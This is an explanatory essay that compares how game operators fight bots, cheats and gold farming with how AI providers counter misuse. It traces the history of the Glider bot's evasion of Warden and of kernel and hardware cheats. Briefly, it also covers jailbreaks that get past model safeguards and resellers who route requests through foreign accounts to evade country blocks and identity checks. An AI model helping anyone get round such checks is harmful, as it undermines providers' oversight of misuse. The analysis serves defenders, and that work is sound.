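# What the fight against cheating and gold farming in online games teaches about defending AI systems from misuse

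## Online games, the trade in game goods, and AI misuse

A massively multiplayer online game (MMO), such as World of Warcraft, RuneScape or EverQuest, is a video game in which many thousands of people share one world that keeps running when players log off. The companies that run these games, called operators, can grant or withdraw access to them. They have spent more than twenty years fighting people who automate play, sell game goods for real money, sell cheating software or exploit programming errors. Companies that offer AI models over the internet now have the similar job of finding the few harmful users among a very large number of customers.

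### How a game comes to have an economy

To play an MMO, a person opens an account with the operator and creates a character. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008), an early academic review of the trade in game goods, takes World of Warcraft as the standard case. A subscription then cost around $15 a month in Western countries, and the game had more than 10 million subscribers, about half of them in East Asia. The character travels through a fantasy world killing monsters, mining, fishing or making things. Dead monsters leave coins and sometimes a valuable item. Fighting also raises the character's level, which makes it strong enough for harder monsters. Players sell what they find to one another for the game's own currency, either directly or through an in-game marketplace.

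Coins mostly enter this economy when somebody spends time on a repetitive task. Characters can hand coins to each other, so a player can get them without putting in the hours. This allows players with free time but little money to trade with players who have money but little free time. Anyone who wants to see the harder parts of the game needs coins, good equipment and a high-level character. Mombiela Laborda (2024), in *Playgrounds as ‘workgrounds’*, describes the two ways to get them: spend hours collecting, or pay someone else to do it.

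Many players spend real money on game goods. Heeks cites a survey in which 22% of players had taken part in real-money trading (the sale of game goods for real money, usually without the operator's permission) and had spent an average of $135. When Sony opened an official marketplace on two EverQuest II servers, 22% of the players there registered to use it. The match is partly coincidence, since the survey counted past trades and Sony counted registrations, but together the figures suggest that demand is more than marginal.

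A buyer of game coins pays on a website at a posted exchange rate, receives a message naming a meeting place inside the game, and goes there to collect the coins from the seller's character. In mid-2008, about $20 bought five million RuneScape coins. Sellers also offer "power-levelling", in which the buyer hands over a username and password and later gets the character back at a higher level. Taking a World of Warcraft character from level 40 to level 60 cost around $50.

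### From spare swords to gold farms

Gold farming is playing a game to produce currency, items or characters for sale. Heeks traces the first cash payments between players to 1987, in the mostly text-based "multi-user dungeons" that came before MMOs. Lees, in *The history of real money trading in MMOs*, gives about the same year, citing the game designers Richard Bartle and Jessica Mulligan, and dates the sale of whole characters to 1989 at the latest. Heeks also mentions a claim that players of an older game, Avatar, were trading for money in the early 1980s, so the usual date of 1987 may be too late.

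For a decade the trade remained a hobby. Then Ultima Online, which opened in 1997, attracted paying players on a new scale, and the auction site eBay gave sellers a place to list their goods. Goods from any new game would be on sale there within a few weeks of its launch. Operators disagreed about the trade. Lehdonvirta (2008), in *Real-Money Trade of Virtual Assets*, recounts that Electronic Arts, which ran Ultima Online, issued an enthusiastic press release about the auctions in April 1999, while Sony, which ran EverQuest, asked eBay to remove its game's auctions.

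The early sellers were players in rich countries selling their surplus game goods. Some earned enough from this to give up the rest of the game, and eventually their other work, and a few began to hire others. Wages were by far their largest cost, and sellers reduced them by moving the work to countries with lower wages and by having programs do it.

Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits*, which Heeks wrote for general readers, links East Asia's readiness for gold farming to the Asian currency crisis of 1997. Governments spent heavily on broadband to revive their economies, and some people who had lost their jobs opened internet cafés, where customers rented computers to play on. The South Korean MMO Lineage, launched in 1998, spread through the region. By 2001 some South Korean cafés had become gold farms, and Chinese workers were farming for Korean and Japanese customers. American traders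 outsourced farming to Mexico and East Asia in 2001 and 2002. Heeks dates the main expansion to late 2003 or early 2004, when the number of farms began to climb from dozens to hundreds and then thousands.

The size of the industry is uncertain. Heeks's best guess for 2008 was about 400,000 workers and $500 million in annual sales, with 80 to 85% of the employment in China, but he admits the evidence is weak. Published estimates for China alone ranged from 100,000 to 500,000 workers, with little explanation, and China's share is a guess based on how often reports mentioned the country. Annual sales could have been $200 million or more than $1 billion. Even the low figure describes an industry with payrolls and customer service staff, a different opponent for game companies than individual players selling spare items.

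### The Chinese trade today

Gold farming has continued even though Western press interest in it faded after about 2010. For *Pay-to-Win Power*, Zheng (2026) interviewed four Chinese people in the trade who work on the North American servers of World of Warcraft Classic, a re-release of the game's early version. They were a solo farmer, the owner of a small studio, a studio worker, and a customer service representative at a large trading company.

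The solo farmer owns a computer hardware shop and farms for extra money. Solo farmers can advertise in the game's chat, but advertising attracts bans that they cannot risk, so they prefer to sell their coins to trading websites. The studio owner has five employees, who bring their own laptops, and supplies more than 200 customers on a single server. To find customers, the studio's workers have their characters join guilds, which are long-standing player clubs, and get to know the members. The three who farm earned roughly $480 to $1,300 a month.

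The large company resembles an ordinary small business, with formal registration, more than twenty employees, and an office in a commercial building. These companies often farm little or nothing themselves. They take orders through a website, pass each one to whichever farmer offers the best rate, and keep a commission. In 2008, Heeks had found fewer middlemen than economic theory would predict for such a risky trade, but in Zheng's account middlemen hold the strongest position in it.

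The trading companies also bear the least risk. When the operator of World of Warcraft blocked the studio's internet address, the studio lost six accounts at once and had to stop work. A trading company has few accounts to lose except the low-level characters it uses for advertising, and it treats losing those as a running cost. Bans therefore fall mainly on the people at the bottom, whom the middleman can replace.

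Zheng reserves the term "gold farmer" for people who play by hand. These farmers dislike automation as much as the operators do. Programs that play around the clock increase the supply of coins and push the price down. Three of the four interviewees said they routinely report such programs to the operator, even though they are breaking its rules themselves. According to Zheng, many farmers have also moved into "playmate" services, in which customers hire them as companions or skilled partners to play and talk with. Customers and farmers don't transfer coins, so the operator has no suspicious transfer to find. Four interviews from one game cannot establish how common any of this is across China, but they are better evidence of how the parts of the business fit together.

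### Four kinds of adversary

Game operators try to stop other activities as well as gold farming, and the people they are trying to stop do not all have the same goals.

A bot is a program that plays an account without a human player. People run bots to get the output of a gold farm without paying its wages, since one person can look after many bots. Bots first hurt nearby players, who find the ore already mined and the monsters already dead. Later they hurt everyone who holds the game's currency, because the extra coins reduce what each coin can buy.

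A real-money trader earns the difference between what a farmer will accept and what a customer will pay, and that margin is much the same whether a person or a bot collected the coins. People disagree about whom the trader harms. Lehdonvirta collects the usual complaints: customers buy a standing that others worked for, which makes it mean less; people who play as a job get in the way of people who play for fun; and some sellers take the money and deliver nothing, leaving the operator's staff to deal with the victim. Cory Ondrejka argues in favor of trade in Second Life, a virtual world that its users largely build themselves, because real money gives people a reason to create things. This seems right about Second Life, but it is much less persuasive for a game in which the paid work is killing the same monster over and over.

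Cheat sellers run a different business, mostly in competitive games such as shooters. A cheat is software or hardware that gives a player an advantage the rules forbid, for example by revealing opponents behind walls or aiming a weapon automatically. The seller wants paying customers, preferably ones who renew every month, and need not play the game. The cheats harm the other players in those customers' matches. An account ban punishes the customer and hurts the seller only if enough customers stop paying.

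Exploiters use flaws in the game to get results its makers did not intend. The classic flaw is the duplication bug, or "dupe", which lets a player copy coins or items. Exploiters may be after money, status or amusement. Their damage can spread faster than a bot runner's, because copying a coin takes no time, and the value of coins depends on the time it takes to earn them.

One person may fall into several of these categories at once. Heeks cites reports of American developers who wrote automation programs or found duplication bugs, then hired workers in Asia to operate them. In 2008 one founder of IGE, a leading broker of game currency, alleged in a legal complaint against the other that the company had sold currency obtained by hacking game code. The distinctions still matter because a remedy for one category can leave another unaffected. Fixing a duplication bug ruins the exploiter's business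 but may help a trader who buys from human farmers, since it removes a cheaper source of coins.

### AI models as a hosted service

The most capable AI models are mostly hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Customers use them through accounts, much as players use an MMO. People type into a website or an app, while software connects through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The provider decides who may have an account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for a phone number and a payment card, and in April 2026 it began to require a photo ID and a live selfie from selected users (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*).

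Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can also control what the model does. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Many providers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak, the closest AI equivalent of a game exploit, is an input that gets past these defences and makes the model give help it should have refused.

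None of this control applies to an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer cannot see users' requests or close their accounts. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also put some of a hosted model's ability outside the provider's control. Somebody who collects enough of the hosted model's answers can train their own model on them.

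Fraud is among the most common kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia using both hand-typed ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts. In August it closed another set, linked to a criminal organisation apparently based in Southeast Asia. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that the organisation's members had used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations and help with internal operations. Much of this is ordinary office work, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message looks the same as anyone else's.

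Cyberattacks are a second form of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) singled out one of them, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. These reports and OpenAI's are limited as evidence because a provider can describe only the misuse it caught, and it chooses which cases to publish.

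The third form, unauthorised resale of access, is the closest counterpart to gold farming. An occupant of a Beijing office building told reporters that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. American providers do not allow the use of their models in China. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resellers get round this by forwarding their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

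### Why compare the two

Game companies and AI companies both serve millions of strangers and cannot vet them all. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the following six months (Anthropic, July 2026). The company does not break the totals down by reason, so the increase might reflect more abuse, better detection, or a few groups that opened accounts in bulk.

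Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 3% of appealed bans in the earlier period (1,700 of 52,000) and about 11% in the later one (42,000 of 398,000). According to Zheng, gold farmers seldom appeal because they know they broke the rules. If AI users behave similarly, the error rate across all bans is probably lower than these figures. But nobody outside the company can check this, and innocent users may not appeal either.

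In both settings, opponents also learn. The stakes differ, since an operator can delete illicit gold but nobody can undo a successful intrusion, but in either case a banned user learns that something about the account gave it away. Qian argues that every control American AI companies have added, from blocking by country to identity checks, has led to a trade in ways around it. Similarly, when eBay banned sales of virtual goods in 2007, hundreds of brokerages opened to sell directly to players. Newcomers can also learn from others. The three farmers Zheng interviewed had all learned their methods from public videos and live streams.

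## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

An adaptation cycle begins when a defender introduces a defence that hinders the attacker. The attacker changes the attack to beat that defence, and the defender then changes the defence in turn. Abuse can also grow without adaptation, for example if twice as many people run the same bot this year as last. When a banned player buys a new account, or takes the same bot to a game with weaker checks, that is displacement rather than adaptation. The rule-breaker goes around the defence, which still works as well as it did before. A defender who mistakes displacement for adaptation may spend a year improving a detector when the problem is that new accounts are cheap.

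Three measures help to show how a cycle is going: how long attackers take to get the attack working again, how long the defender then takes to detect the new version, and what share of the attackers quit. The first two together determine how much of the time the attack works. If a bot's author needs two days to repair it and the operator needs another 98 to detect the repaired version, the bot works 98% of the time, however many accounts the operator banned on the first day. The share who quit is the hardest to measure, because the operator's records look the same whether an attacker gave up or returned unnoticed under another name.

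### Glider and Warden, 2005 to 2008

Michael Donnelly, a programmer, wrote the World of Warcraft bot Glider in March 2005. He told Tom's Hardware, in *A chat with a World of Warcraft bot programmer*, that his friends had reached the highest level and he had no time to catch up. Glider read the game's memory to find the character's health and the nearby monsters, then pressed keys as a player would. Donnelly began selling it that summer through his company, MDY Industries, for $15 to $25. In the 2010 appeal ruling from the lawsuit that followed, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Callahan writes that Donnelly did not at first design Glider to avoid detection.

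He soon had a reason to, because in September 2005 Blizzard, the game's operator, used a scanner called Warden to ban most Glider users. MDY Industries and Blizzard Entertainment's joint court filing, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, later described Warden's two parts. One searched the player's computer for the code of known forbidden programs before the player could log in. The other ran during play and sent Blizzard the contents of selected parts of the game's memory. A game server receives only what a character does in the game, but with Warden, Blizzard could also see what was running on the player's machine.

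*In plain English* (2007), a post on a rival toolmaker's blog, On Warden, dates Warden's introduction to July 2005. Donnelly told Cheung in *TG Daily interview* that a version from late September specifically looked for Glider. Blizzard may therefore have had the scanner for two months before aiming it at Glider.

Donnelly changed the program, and by late 2005 Warden detected it only occasionally. He also charged $5 a month for extra protection. But he said in the same interview with Tom's Hardware that Glider could not put its own code into the game or alter the game's data, because a simple check could find either.

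Donnelly admitted that Blizzard, which controlled the game's software, could detect anything on public sale if it tried hard enough. He did not expect to win on technical grounds, so he planned to make trying "bad business". Blizzard had a limited number of programmers and testers, and a hasty change might ban innocent customers or crash their games. On Warden describes one such mistake in July 2007, when Blizzard banned users of a harmless program that shared a component with a botting tool and quickly had to reverse the bans.

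Blizzard's staff also looked for bots inside the game. Game masters, the employees who help and police players, would send a suspected bot a message, or move its character and watch whether it kept walking in circles. Donnelly added alarms that went off when either happened. An alarm only helps a user who is close enough to hear it, so cautious users lost some of the convenience of a program meant to play while they slept. Donnelly also dropped his policy that Glider would never fight other players, because a character that ignores an attacker looks suspicious.

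The software contest came to depend on how quickly bot makers noticed changes to Warden. Blizzard sent Warden to players when they logged in and could replace it at any moment. It used about 318 copies that differed in form but did the same thing, to make real changes hard for outsiders to notice. The developer who wrote "On Warden" also made ISXWarden, which hid users of a botting tool called Inner Space. He wrote that Warden was "effectively useless the vast majority of the time" because it caught people only between an update and the moment its opponents noticed, and they had been tracking updates and warning one another since early 2006. He had a reason to make Warden look weak, but his description fits the court's statement that it seldom caught Glider.

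In 2007 Blizzard stopped Glider users from getting their usual warning that Warden had changed. This account comes from a player's blog, Serial Ganker's *Kowabunga! It's a BANWAVE!!* (2008), so its details are less reliable than those in the court papers. Inner Space users ran ISXWarden, which shut the game down whenever Warden changed, and they passed the news to Glider users. In May Blizzard found a way to identify Inner Space users but did not ban them yet. It then sent a new Warden to everybody except them. Inner Space users therefore had no change to report, and Glider users were exposed for about 48 hours, until Donnelly found the change while testing his own warning system. On June 11 Blizzard banned the Glider users it had caught and every Inner Space user.

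That November, Blizzard gave each copy of Warden a different cryptographic routine, so toolmakers could no longer check all the copies at once. *On Warden* objected that honest customers had also lost an independent check on what Warden did on their computers. The objection was right, even if it came from someone whose business depended on such checks.

The next big wave of bans came on May 20, 2008. Blizzard left Warden unchanged and put the detection code in an ordinary game update. Both toolmakers routinely searched updates for such code, but they missed it. Donnelly had foreseen the move in 2005, when he said that Blizzard could hide a few simple checks in the game's own code and make them almost impossible to find. Many of his customers still lost between two and five accounts. Shacknews' *Blizzard Bans WoW Botters in Massive Crackdown* (2008) found hundreds of posts about the bans on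 Glider's forum, some asking for refunds and at least one urging other users to stop.

Inner Space's author took about two months, until mid-August 2007, to fix the problem behind that summer's bans. In 2008 he released a new version within about a day, which he believed worked but could not be sure. The two big ban waves were eleven months apart, so Inner Space was unsafe for roughly two of those eleven months, not counting the smaller bans that Blizzard issued most weeks. Users took longer to recover than the software did because they had to raise a new character. A commenter on Serial Ganker's post boasted that this took two weeks.

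Nobody measured how many people quit. Virtually Blind (2008), a legal blog, reproduces a filing in which MDY says its sales of Glider grew from about 20 in the first month to more than 100,000 by February 2008. That growth is little evidence of adaptation. MDY also reported only about 30,000 active Glider accounts, a figure that On Warden's *More rambling on MDY v Blizzard* (2008) repeats. Many buyers had apparently stopped using Glider, but bans are only one possible reason. Some may have finished raising a character or grown tired of the game.

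Even deciding who has quit is difficult. In Bot Condom's *A History of Banwaves* (2008), a long-time Glider user describes losing a main account in November 2006 and playing other games for a few months. That December, anyone counting the cheaters who had quit would have recorded a success for Blizzard. But the user returned with a new account for the game's first expansion, lost a different account in May 2008, and replaced that one too.

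In September 2008 both companies agreed that Glider could evade both parts of Warden, and that MDY had changed Glider in response to each new detection method. The sales stopped only after a court order the following year.

### Cheats in shooter games

Shooter games have seen a longer back-and-forth, in which cheat makers moved further and further from the game's own software. Some early cheats needed no program. A player could see through walls by replacing the game's image files with transparent ones. In response, anti-cheat software computes a fingerprint of each file and compares it with the correct one, according to a history of anti-cheat software on the blog of the French engineering school EPITA. This let operators detect altered files, but cheat makers could tamper with the check, or leave the files alone and read opponents' positions from the computer's memory while the game ran.

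Scanners such as PunkBuster, which appeared in 2000, searched that memory for the code of known cheats, much as antivirus software looks for viruses. Once a scanner's makers had a copy of a cheat, their scanner could detect it on every customer's machine, so cheat makers could no longer sell one unchanging program. Some gave their programs innocent names. Others hid them more effectively in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what ordinary programs can access. A cheat running there can conceal itself from a scanner running outside it.

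Anti-cheat companies followed with kernel drivers of their own. According to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025), such a driver can intercept one program's attempts to write into another's memory and search for code that doesn't belong to a proper module. It can also refuse to start the game if it finds a driver known to be dangerous. Cheat makers need dangerous drivers because Windows normally accepts only signed code in its kernel. They exploit a flaw in a legitimate, signed driver to get their own code in. They therefore depend on other companies' mistakes, and a flawed driver becomes much less useful once anti-cheat makers learn to block it.

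Collins, Muench and Chothia concluded in *Watching the Watchers*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, that cheats and anti-cheat software change faster than malware and the tools against it. They looked at four drivers that criminals and other hackers had used in real attacks. Several anti-cheat products block all four.

Some defences give the operator no new information but make the cheat maker's job harder. Ordinary game updates move the data that cheats rely on to new places in memory, which breaks the cheats until their makers catch up. One system goes further and gives each player a different build of the game, which it replaces at intervals. A cheat maker must then produce a version for every build or write a program that can find the data by itself, which is much harder. Vanguard, the anti-cheat software for the shooter Valorant, keeps important data in an area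 of memory that only approved parts of the game can read.

This escalation also burdens honest players, who have to give a game company's software the deepest access to their computers. EPITA mentions a case in which attackers used the anti-cheat driver of the game Genshin Impact to switch off antivirus software before installing ransomware.

The next kind of cheat moved off the player's main computer. A special card can read that computer's memory directly, without involving the processor, and pass what it finds to a second computer that displays opponents' positions. This leaves no cheat program for the anti-cheat software to find. The method costs more and is less convenient, because it needs extra hardware and usually a second machine. *From Exploit to Enforcement* (Künstner, Olsen and Skejø-Andresen, 2024) called such arrangements "virtually undetectable", which now looks too strong.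 Collins and colleagues describe anti-cheat software that inspects every connected device and disables any that is obviously a memory-reading card. The cards now imitate innocent devices such as network cards, and a good imitation has to behave like a network card as well as carry the right name.

A computer-vision cheat works from the video picture instead of the game's memory. SecureWorld's *AI Is Cheating at Video Games* (2026) describes a version in which a second machine receives a copy of the picture, an image-recognition model finds the opponents, and a device disguised as a normal mouse moves the aim. This leaves almost nothing for anti-cheat software on the player's computer to inspect. But the cheater gives up a lot, because the program has only the information shown to the player. It can aim at a visible opponent but cannot find one behind a wall. The article has no figures on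 how common these cheats are, but it reports that companies now sell them as consumer products.

The operator can still examine the play itself. A server can check for aim that moves in perfectly straight lines or reactions too fast for a human. The operator of the shooter PUBG already uses AI models to look for abnormal behaviour. PUBG's *Dev Letter* (2025) reports that between June and November 2025 detections rose about 2.5 times and detection time fell by more than 90%. Studies of adaptation need figures like the fall in detection time, but PUBG gives no starting point in hours or days. The rise in detections could come from better models or from more cheaters. PUBG has also caught cheaters disguising themselves as skilled, honest players. This disguise also makes the cheat less effective, since a cheater who wants to look human has to miss sometimes.

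Collins and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to compete next in the hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system, and the history so far gives no reason to think the contest will end there.

### Do these races ever end?

Künstner and colleagues write that the conflict is cyclical and has no definitive solution. This is a fair description of cheating as a whole, but too pessimistic about particular kinds.

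Teleporting is the best counterexample. In a badly designed game, the player's machine reports the character's position and the server accepts it, so a cheater can report a position on the far side of the map. The server can prevent this by comparing each reported position with the previous one, calculating the speed, and putting the character back if the move was impossible. According to EPITA's history, these checks made teleporting and basic speed cheats almost useless. Where cheaters still teleport, as in Fall Guys, the server relies too much on what players' machines report, probably because the operator would have to pay to check everything for a very large number of players. GTA Online has had similar trouble with players who create money and vehicles from nothing.

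The speed check worked because it applies to the result, whatever program produced it, and uses facts the server already has. Warden, which did not work, looked for signs of a particular program, and Donnelly could change those signs. Even a cheater who knows exactly how the speed check works can't cross the map in a second.

The same method could not have stopped Glider. Donnelly stressed that his bot did nothing, such as teleporting, that a human player could not do. The only rule it broke was that a person should be playing, and a server cannot directly detect who is at the keyboard. Wallhacks survive for a related reason, because they break no rule of movement or combat and the server cannot check what appears on the player's screen. An operator can therefore block an attack permanently if the attack has to produce a result that the server can identify as impossible. If an honest player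 might produce the same result, the operator must again look for signs of cheating, and the two sides keep adapting to each other.

### After a ban from an AI service

Providers of hosted AI models start from a stronger position than Blizzard did in 2005, because users cannot take the safeguards apart the way toolmakers took apart Warden. But a provider often cannot tell from a request what the sender intends, just as a game company cannot tell from its servers who is at the keyboard.

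The threat reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only the cases these companies caught, which limits what outsiders can learn about what banned users do next. A provider can report that a banned user returned only if it recognises them. It will usually see nothing if the user moves to a competitor or runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The published cases will therefore tend to overstate how often banned users return to the same service rather than go elsewhere, and to overrepresent those who return carelessly.

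Anthropic's ban totals don't show whether banned users return, because they count accounts rather than people. A person banned ten times adds ten to the total. OpenAI's two closures of scam accounts also don't show whether the same group had returned or a second one had appeared.

Resellers of AI access are easier to track because they have to advertise to customers. The trade that Qian describes includes both displacement and adaptation. Registering accounts abroad to get around a country block is displacement, because the block still works against everyone who doesn't do this. Resellers adapt when they find a way to pass an identity check, and the provider then has to change the check.

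## Detecting bots, cheats and organised groups

A detection signal is any observable trait that separates rule-breakers from ordinary users, as long as the rule-breakers don't know about it or can't easily change it. Glider's code in the memory of a player's computer was a signal until Donnelly learned that Warden was checking for it. Operators get signals from the player's computer, the server's record of play, links between accounts, and complaints from other players.

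### Where signals come from and how operators lose them

Software on the player's computer can detect the cheat program itself, which is very direct evidence of cheating. But the cheat's author can install the same software and keep changing the cheat until it is no longer detected. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) write in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* that bot developers easily get around such checks, and that most operators now prefer to analyse the logs on their own servers.

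A bot can't keep its actions out of those logs, because the server has to carry out each action. Kang and colleagues compared bots with humans in the Korean MMO Aion. About 60% of the bots gathered more than 5,000 items a day, while humans rarely gathered more than 1,000. Bots also formed parties (temporary teams) with other bots and stayed in them for hours after human players would have finished the mission. In Ragnarok Online, *Identifying MMORPG Bots* found that how regularly commands arrived also helped to tell bots from people.

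Operators lose these signals when bots slow down or vary their routine. A fixed limit is the easiest to beat. If an operator bans anyone who plays 20 hours a day, a bot's owner who discovers the limit can stop the bot at 19. Game updates can also make the signals less reliable, because new content changes what honest players do.

Shared internet addresses and transfers of goods can link accounts. A gold farm with a hundred characters has to pool their earnings before selling them. It can try to hide these links by using separate connections and moving the goods by longer routes, but both take money or time.

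Other players notice things that an operator might not think to measure, such as a character walking into the same wall for an hour. Some of the players keenest to report others are competitors, like the gold farmers Zheng interviewed who report bots. Operators get few reports when bots work in places few players visit. Reports are also easy to abuse. People report opponents who have beaten them, and an operator that banned on the number of reports alone would let any large guild get its rivals banned. Reports are more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate.

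### Self-similarity

Most bots repeat a short routine for days. *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to measure this repetition. The researchers worked with NCSOFT, the South Korean company that runs Aion, Lineage and Blade & Soul, and used logs from all three games.

Each time a character does something, the server records an event of a certain type, such as killing a monster or receiving an item. The Lineage data had 165 event types. The researchers divided a week of each player's log into five-minute periods and counted the events of each type in each period. The counts for one period form a vector, which here means an ordered list of numbers. In a game with only four event types, the vector (0, 1, 1, 3) would mean that the character had no events of the first type, one each of the second and third, and three of the fourth.

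The next step reduces each vector to a single number, its cosine similarity to a vector of ones. This is the sum of the counts divided by (√n × √s), where n is the number of event types and s is the sum of the squared counts. For (0, 1, 1, 3) this gives 5 / (√4 × √11), or about 0.75. The similarity is 1 if the character produced every type of event equally often, and it falls as one or two types come to dominate. Three more periods with the vectors (2, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) would give 0.94, 0.87 and 0.50.

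The last step asks how much these numbers vary. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far they typically lie from their average, and the self-similarity score is

H = 1 − σ/2.

In the example σ is about 0.17, so H is about 0.92. A bot that did exactly the same things in every period would have a σ of 0 and an H of 1. The cosines of counts always lie between 0 and 1, so over a week of play σ can hardly exceed 0.5 and H can hardly fall below 0.75. The differences that matter therefore lie in a narrower band than the scale Lee and colleagues describe, which runs down to about 0.5 for varied play.

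The score also reflects only how evenly a character spread its actions over the types, not which types they were. The vectors (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) have the same cosine, so a person who alternated between two quite different activities could look repetitive. A character that mostly stands idle also gets a high score. The researchers therefore added 13 other features, including play time, level and number of trades. They combined them all with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability that the player is a bot.

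The researchers needed players known to be bots or humans to train and test this. NCSOFT's game masters, who can make themselves invisible and move instantly to any character, watched randomly chosen characters at play. At least two game masters judged each character independently, and the researchers kept only those on which all observers agreed. This gave them 650 bots and 549 humans across the three games.

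The detector's AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give 0.5. Self-similarity alone achieved 0.90 in Lineage, 0.96 in Aion and 0.83 in Blade & Soul, and adding the other features raised these to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.94. This is good evidence that repetition is a useful signal in more than one game, but weaker evidence for a universal rule. In the full model, a higher self-similarity score raised the estimated chance of a bot in Aion but lowered it in the other two games. Overlap between the features may explain this difference, but NCSOFT still couldn't simply copy the weights from one game to the next.

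NCSOFT used the system and banned more than 15,000 bot users. Lee and colleagues expected bots to struggle to evade it, because a bot's most profitable routine is usually also its most repetitive. Adding a few random actions barely changes the score, and adding many reduces the bot's income. This is a better defence than secrecy because it would still work if the bot's owner knew the formula.

The method failed on one server, however, because it needs a long record and many bots there played less than 10 hours a week, compared with about 160 for the average bot. The researchers had calculated that a Lineage bot must run for about 120 hours a month to earn back its $25 subscription. But this server was new, coins were scarce, and their price in real money was at least ten times higher than on older servers, so a few hours of farming were enough to make a profit. The method can also miss someone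 who plays normally in the evening and leaves a bot running overnight, because the mixed record may keep the score below the limit over a whole week.

### Following the gold

The short-playing bots all sent their goods to a central character. Trade-network analysis looks for this kind of pattern. It treats each character as a point and draws a line between two points when goods pass from one to the other.

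*Dark gold* (Keegan et al., 2010) was among the first papers to study hidden networks in MMOs this way. Ahmad and Keegan also compared a gold-farming network in EverQuest II with a real drug-trafficking ring and found that the two used very similar techniques to stay in business, according to The Escapist's *Gold Farmers Mimic Behavior of Drug Dealers*. Both kinds of network have to move goods through many people without letting one arrest or ban expose everyone.

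*Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the method. It analyses three months of trade on one of Aion's 17 servers and describes a farming group as having three kinds of character. Farmers collect coins and items. Merchants take the items and sell them to other players for coins. Bankers hold the group's coins and deliver them to customers who have paid real money.

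Inside such a group, many farmers give coins to one banker and get nothing back. Ordinary players also give coins away, but mostly to a few friends. Kwon and colleagues therefore kept only the gifts of coins, discarding normal sales and also gifts of items, because honest players often give items away. The remaining network contained just under 10% of the characters and 2% of the transactions, but 62% of the money that changed hands.

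They then looked for chains of gifts at least three levels deep and wrote rules for each role. For example, gifts had to make up more than 80% of a farmer's transactions and more than 95% of a banker's. The rules also covered a character's level, its position in the network and the amount of money involved. One measure of position is betweenness centrality, which counts how often a character lies on the shortest chain of trades between two others. Merchants scored high because they connected farmers with bankers. A few customers who had bought from several groups also scored high, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

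In the first month the rules found 475 farmers, 71 bankers and 9 merchants. Such strict rules would miss many members, so the researchers added characters that had both logged in from the same range of internet addresses as the group and traded with it. The total rose from 555 to 2,811. Requiring both conditions protects an innocent player who uses the same internet café as a gold farm but has never traded with it. Over the full three months, the method found 3,818 characters in 49 groups, and only 76 of them were bankers. The operator later began banning mainly bankers, and it confiscated more money with far fewer bans.

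Kwon and colleagues tested the method by starting from randomly chosen characters on the operator's ban list and searching outwards. They found 692 characters, of whom 601, or 87%, were on the list. The other 91 might be innocent players or farmers the operator had missed. The 601 may also include some of the characters the search started from, which would inflate that percentage. The test also cannot measure how many farmers the search missed.

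A single sale of gold looks much like a present to a friend because the customer pays outside the game, which is a good reason to judge whole groups rather than single transfers. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) looked for communities of traders in about six million transactions and used them to infer which transfers were sales. *Show Me Your Account* (2019) takes a related approach to single characters, arguing that a bot can imitate a human's movements but can't avoid leaving a financial record.

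That seems right for anyone who sells coins, since the coins have to reach the customer. But farmers can change the route. Kwon and colleagues saw groups move their store of money and change how they traded after bans, and some stopped work for a while before recruiting again. The "playmate" services that Zheng describes leave no such trail.

### Why test results look better than practice

Kang and colleagues combined many of these signals. Their data covered 88 days of play in Aion and 49,739 characters, of which NCSOFT had identified 7,702 as bots. They started with 114 features, such as how often a character sat down and how varied its social interactions were, and kept the 62 most informative. They trained four programs, and the best was a random forest, which classifies each character by a vote among many simple decision trees.

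The program classified 96.1% of the characters correctly. But about 85% of the characters were human, so labelling every character human would have been right about 85% of the time, which makes precision and recall more informative than accuracy. Precision, the share of flagged characters that were on the ban list, was 95.6%. Recall, the share of banned characters that the program flagged, was 74.2%, so it missed about a quarter of the known bots, or nearly 2,000 characters.

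Both figures depend on NCSOFT's ban list, which can't include bots the company hasn't caught. Kang and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent false positives (innocent users whom a detector flags) were bots the company had missed. They checked these cases week by week and found bots among them. But researchers who assumed this about every false positive could never discover that their detector had flagged an innocent user.

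Some people were also mislabelled as bots. *Understand Watchdogs* (Park, Park and Kim, 2020) used what appears to be a later version of the same data, with almost as many players but only 6,213 bots. NCSOFT had kept correcting its labels when customer inquiries or other checks showed that a supposed bot was a person. If these corrections explain most of the difference, more than a thousand of the "bots" in the earlier data were people, and a detector that flagged them was scored as correct.

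Lee and colleagues' labels are more reliable, because people had watched each character. But the researchers excluded every case on which the observers disagreed, and so lost the characters that are hardest to classify. The operator of a live game has to decide about those characters too.

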